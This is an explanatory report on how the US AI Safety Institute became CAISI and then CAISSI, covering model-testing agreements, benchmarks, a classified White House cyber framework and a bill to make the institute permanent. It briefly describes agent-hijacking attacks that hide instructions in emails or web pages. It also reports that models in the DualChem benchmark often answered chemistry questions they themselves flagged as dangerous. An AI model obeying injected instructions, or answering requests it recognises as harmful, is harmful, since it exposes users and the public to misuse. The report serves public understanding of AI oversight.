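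ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026), its report on the day, says speakers wanted to add AI to the risk and security programmes that companies already run. Because data is lacking on dangers that have not yet occurred, they discussed using capability thresholds (levels of ability that trigger extra precautions) and threat modelling (working out how someone could cause harm) instead. They also asked how an auditor can certify a system that keeps changing after the audit. The panellists saw gaps in current frameworks for privacy, identity and permissions when one AI agent passes work to another. ANSI reported no new commitments from the AI companies.

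The summit included a legal forum on how AI is changing standards licensing and intellectual property protection (ANSI, 2026). Many standards organisations fund their work partly by selling copyrighted documents, so they have reason to worry about AI tools that can reproduce or summarise those documents. At the same time, Locascio told IFAN that the industry had spent decades delivering PDFs and now had to provide standards in digital forms that fit into customers' own systems.

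CSIS scheduled a webcast with Locascio for 2 October 2026. The announcement, *Standards and Statecraft*, said she would argue that the United States has to play "the long game" to stay a leader in standards.

Locascio is not known to have commented publicly on the revocation of EO 14110, the instruction to edit the AI RMF or the renaming of the institute. This is not evidence that she approved or disapproved of them.

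## From AI Safety Institute to CAISI and CAISSI

The Trump administration kept the testing institute that Biden's officials had placed at NIST, but renamed it twice. The institute still tests AI models with their developers' consent, and now has agreements with five large companies, up from two when Locascio left. Its stated priorities have shifted from broad safety concerns to national security and competition with other countries. In 2026 the White House and the security agencies gained much more say over how the government tests AI.

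### The first months of 2025

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in early February 2025, about two weeks after Trump took office. Reuters reported that the administration did not plan to send any of her former staff to that month's international AI summit in Paris, although the United States chaired the network of national AI safety institutes.

Axios reported on 19 February that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees. These are usually people in their first year or two in a federal job, and agencies can dismiss them more easily than other staff. AISI was barely a year old, so it probably had an unusually high share of them. There is no public count of the people it lost.

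NIST also changed the terms for companies, universities and other groups in the institute's consortium. Wired reported in March that the new agreement no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness", and that NIST was asking members to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". NIST had also removed work on labelling synthetic content and tracking its origin from the agreement. The institute's direction was therefore changing almost three months before it was renamed.

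### Lutnick's new mission

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives the new centre six tasks, which overlap a good deal with AISI's work under Biden.

| Subject | AISI under Biden | CAISI, June 2025 | Change |
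|---|---|---|---|
| Home | NIST | NIST | Kept |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Kept |
| Testing | Cyber, biological and general capabilities, and safeguards against misuse | Unclassified tests of national security risks, mainly cyber, biological and chemical | Kept, with a narrower focus |
| Guidance | Managing misuse and other risks | Measuring and improving security, and helping industry write voluntary standards | Kept, with more weight on security |
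| Synthetic content | Watermarks and other ways to identify it | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Work abroad | Joint testing and shared methods with allied institutes | Resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology and seeking US dominance of AI standards | New aim; allied institutes not mentioned |
| Foreign AI | No published evaluations of adversaries' models | Assessing adversaries' models, their adoption, and possible backdoors or covert influence | Added |

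The word "safety" appears in the announcement only as part of the institute's old name. Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. AISI had already tested models for cybersecurity and biosecurity risks. But Biden's definition of a dangerous model in EO 14110 also covered systems that evade human control through deception, which Lutnick did not mention. CAISI could still study such deception, since his list is not exhaustive, but staff might first have to show that the risk was demonstrable.

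Lutnick complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and promised that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators. His complaint poorly describes AISI's testing, which was voluntary. In the same statement, he promised that commercial AI would remain secure to "our national security standards".

Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reported that CAISI would keep writing guidance and running tests, but would now support the administration's light-touch approach to regulation. A week after the announcement, NIST (2025) assured its advisory committee that CAISI would stay inside the agency and work with its Information Technology Laboratory.

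In an opinion article published by the Harvard Kennedy School, Paulo Carvao (2025) argued that the new name marked a larger change, from long-term risk reduction and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness "above all". The institute's later work partly supports this argument, but testing did not become less important.

### What the institute has done since

In September 2025, CAISI published its first major evaluation of foreign AI, which covered models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

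AISI had developed this kind of test under Biden. In January 2025 its staff published experiments on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The best new attack worked 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one. CAISI continued this technical work and started an initiative on standards for AI agents in early 2026, but a cabinet secretary now used the test results differently.

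CAISI also kept publishing guidance on methods. In early 2026 it released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on using automated benchmarks to evaluate language models, and took comments until 31 March, ExecutiveGov reported. In October it issued guidance on handling incidents that occur while developers are training AI models.

#### More companies, new terms

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 model assessments by then. AISI had published two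 joint pre-release tests by the time Locascio left, but the figures are not directly comparable because CAISI did not publish all its assessments.

Meta was not among the five companies, so SecureWorld slightly overstated the case when it wrote that every major US developer of the most advanced AI models was now taking part. Still, the agreements are good evidence that Trump's officials had not lost interest in testing. Axios called the announcement a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails. The priorities that Carvao criticised in July 2025 had shifted again within a year.

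NIST renamed the consortium the same month. Its old name, the AI Safety Institute Consortium, had outlasted the institute's own by 11 months.

#### A chemistry test with Scale AI

A joint research project with Scale AI has lasted through all three of the institute's names. Scale, which builds tests and data for AI developers and governments, announced the research agreement with AISI in February 2025. The project's first benchmark, DualChem, came out on 28 October 2026. Scale's policy head, Max Fenkell, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that the government chose chemistry as the subject.

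DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and synthesising compounds. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to refuse. The DualChem questions are ambiguous because the same process might help someone make a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

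Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They typically answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%, or about 400 questions. The researchers also found large differences between the models' and experts' judgements of how dangerous each question was. Even when a model identified a question as having potentially harmful uses, it usually answered.

Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, said the models did not follow the pattern expected of a careful model, which is to refuse most often when the risk is high and the benefit is low. This matters more for safety than the accuracy scores. Better training data might help a model that cannot recognise a dangerous question, but these models often recognised the danger and did not act on it.

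The accuracy scores are harder to interpret. Sehwag said the team wanted to study uplift, or how much more a person can do with a model than without it. A model can answer a chemistry question correctly without providing uplift, because a novice might not be able to follow the answer in a laboratory or might have found it in a textbook anyway. Scale also has a commercial interest in the project, and Fenkell said the company could easily build similar tests in any other field the government cared about.

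The institute is now working on the uplift problem more directly. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the institute's draft guide, which was published on 24 November and is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. The most direct way to measure uplift is to give two similar groups of people the same task, let only one group use the model and compare the results. Such studies are slow and expensive, and for a dangerous task the researchers need a harmless but realistic substitute. The draft continues AISI's January 2025 work on "marginal risk", which is much the same idea as uplift.

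### The White House testing framework

On 2 June 2026, Trump set up a second route for testing advanced models. In Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains in full, he gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. It works roughly like this:

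1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The government assesses the model's cyber capabilities with a classified set of benchmarks, and the NSA's director decides.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose partners for early access, so that they can use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

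Trump wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorised compulsory licensing or approval of new models. A developer can therefore decline to take part, and can release a model that worries the government.

NIST has a small formal role. The three lead agencies had to consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, when they designed the system. But Trump did not require the NSA's director to consult NIST or the Commerce Department when deciding whether a model is covered. Lutnick had assigned CAISI unclassified evaluations in 2025, so the new classified benchmarks fell outside its main job. The order covers only cyber capabilities, however, which leaves CAISI more room to work on biology and chemistry.

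In June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who should review powerful models and how much the public should see. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote about the reports to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

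Some results are kept secret for good reasons, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help criminals, and developers can train models to pass a test once they know its contents. But a bank or hospital that wants to buy a model cannot use secret results. It is unclear whether the pause has ended. Scale published the DualChem results, and the institute's November draft is about methods, so neither is an official report on a company's model.

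Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Trump had told agencies to design it with developers, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the White House briefed companies that month. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way, and said companies not at the briefing would struggle to decide whether to join.

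The White House announced no agreements after the meeting, and the evaluation standards stayed classified, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework, and there is no sign of a release since. Reuters wrote in October that the institute plays a role in the framework, but outsiders can't tell how large that role is without the text.

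### Changing leaders and a third name

Chris Fall became CAISI's director in April 2026. He had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science and then worked at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. He resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce Department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

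Arvind Raman took over as acting director of CAISI two weeks after NIST announced his confirmation as its own director on 6 July (NIST, 2026). Until then, NIST had not had a confirmed director since Locascio left about 18 months earlier. Raman now had to run both the agency and its most politically exposed office. Officials expected to name a permanent head for CAISI within weeks, but no appointment is publicly known.

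On 29 September Trump signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the institute's third name.

In other fields "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human. Trump's order uses the term for everything US law already defines as AI, so a simple program that ranks job applications could qualify. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. Trump had argued at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and he then ran a poll on his social network. About 65% of more than 50,000 votes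 went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also argued that the old name suggests tools that merely copy human thinking.

Kratsios had 60 days to draft a new legal definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the current one. The deadline was 28 November, and no draft appears to be public. A new definition could matter more to the institute than its new name, because it might change which systems future laws cover. The change from CAISI to CAISSI brought no new list of tasks like Lutnick's in 2025.

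A reported staff move might have more practical effect. On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarised the story, they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, around the time Fall became director, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the institute. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the institute's leaders closer to White House decisions about AI.

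That could help the institute get its findings to people who can act on them, but it could also make them look less independent, especially if a result embarrassed the president or a company he favoured. The institute benefits from NIST's reputation for neutrality only while people believe scientists control its tests.

Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department has publicly confirmed that the three officials moved. *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Trump replaced Cairncross in November with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, so at least part of the reported plan needed revising. NIST was still publishing CAISSI's work as its own on 24 November, so the institute itself had not left NIST, even if its senior staff had.

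### The bill to make it permanent

Congress could settle the institute's status by law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) on 18 June with three other Republicans and one Democrat, Valerie Foushee. MeriTalk reported that he was following a recommendation from the bipartisan AI task force he had helped lead in the previous Congress. A week later the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee approved the bill unanimously.

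The House Science Committee's version (2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials CAISI. The centre would remain at NIST, run voluntary evaluations and develop voluntary standards. Information that developers gave it would be protected from public disclosure and from use by regulators, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *AI Security and Innovation Act*. That might persuade cautious companies to share more, but it would also limit what the public learned.

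Members added one task that goes beyond Lutnick's 2025 list. According to the House Science Committee, an amendment from George Whitesides, a California Democrat, would have the centre assess trends in autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers. This could make models improve too quickly for testers to keep up.

The main disagreement was over money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice the $10 million maximum that Congress provided for 2026. Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit on how many technical experts it could hire. The $20 million would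 not be guaranteed, since an authorisation only permits spending and Congress still has to provide the money each year.

The bill does not seem to have moved since. PolicyRisk still listed it as in committee in late August, with no record of a later vote by the full House. Obernolte was also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader draft that would combine a permanent institute with safety provisions for frontier models and limits on state AI laws. That could give the institute another chance to pass, but it would tie an idea with unanimous committee support to a much more contested one. If neither chamber acts before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, Obernolte or a colleague will have to introduce the bill again.
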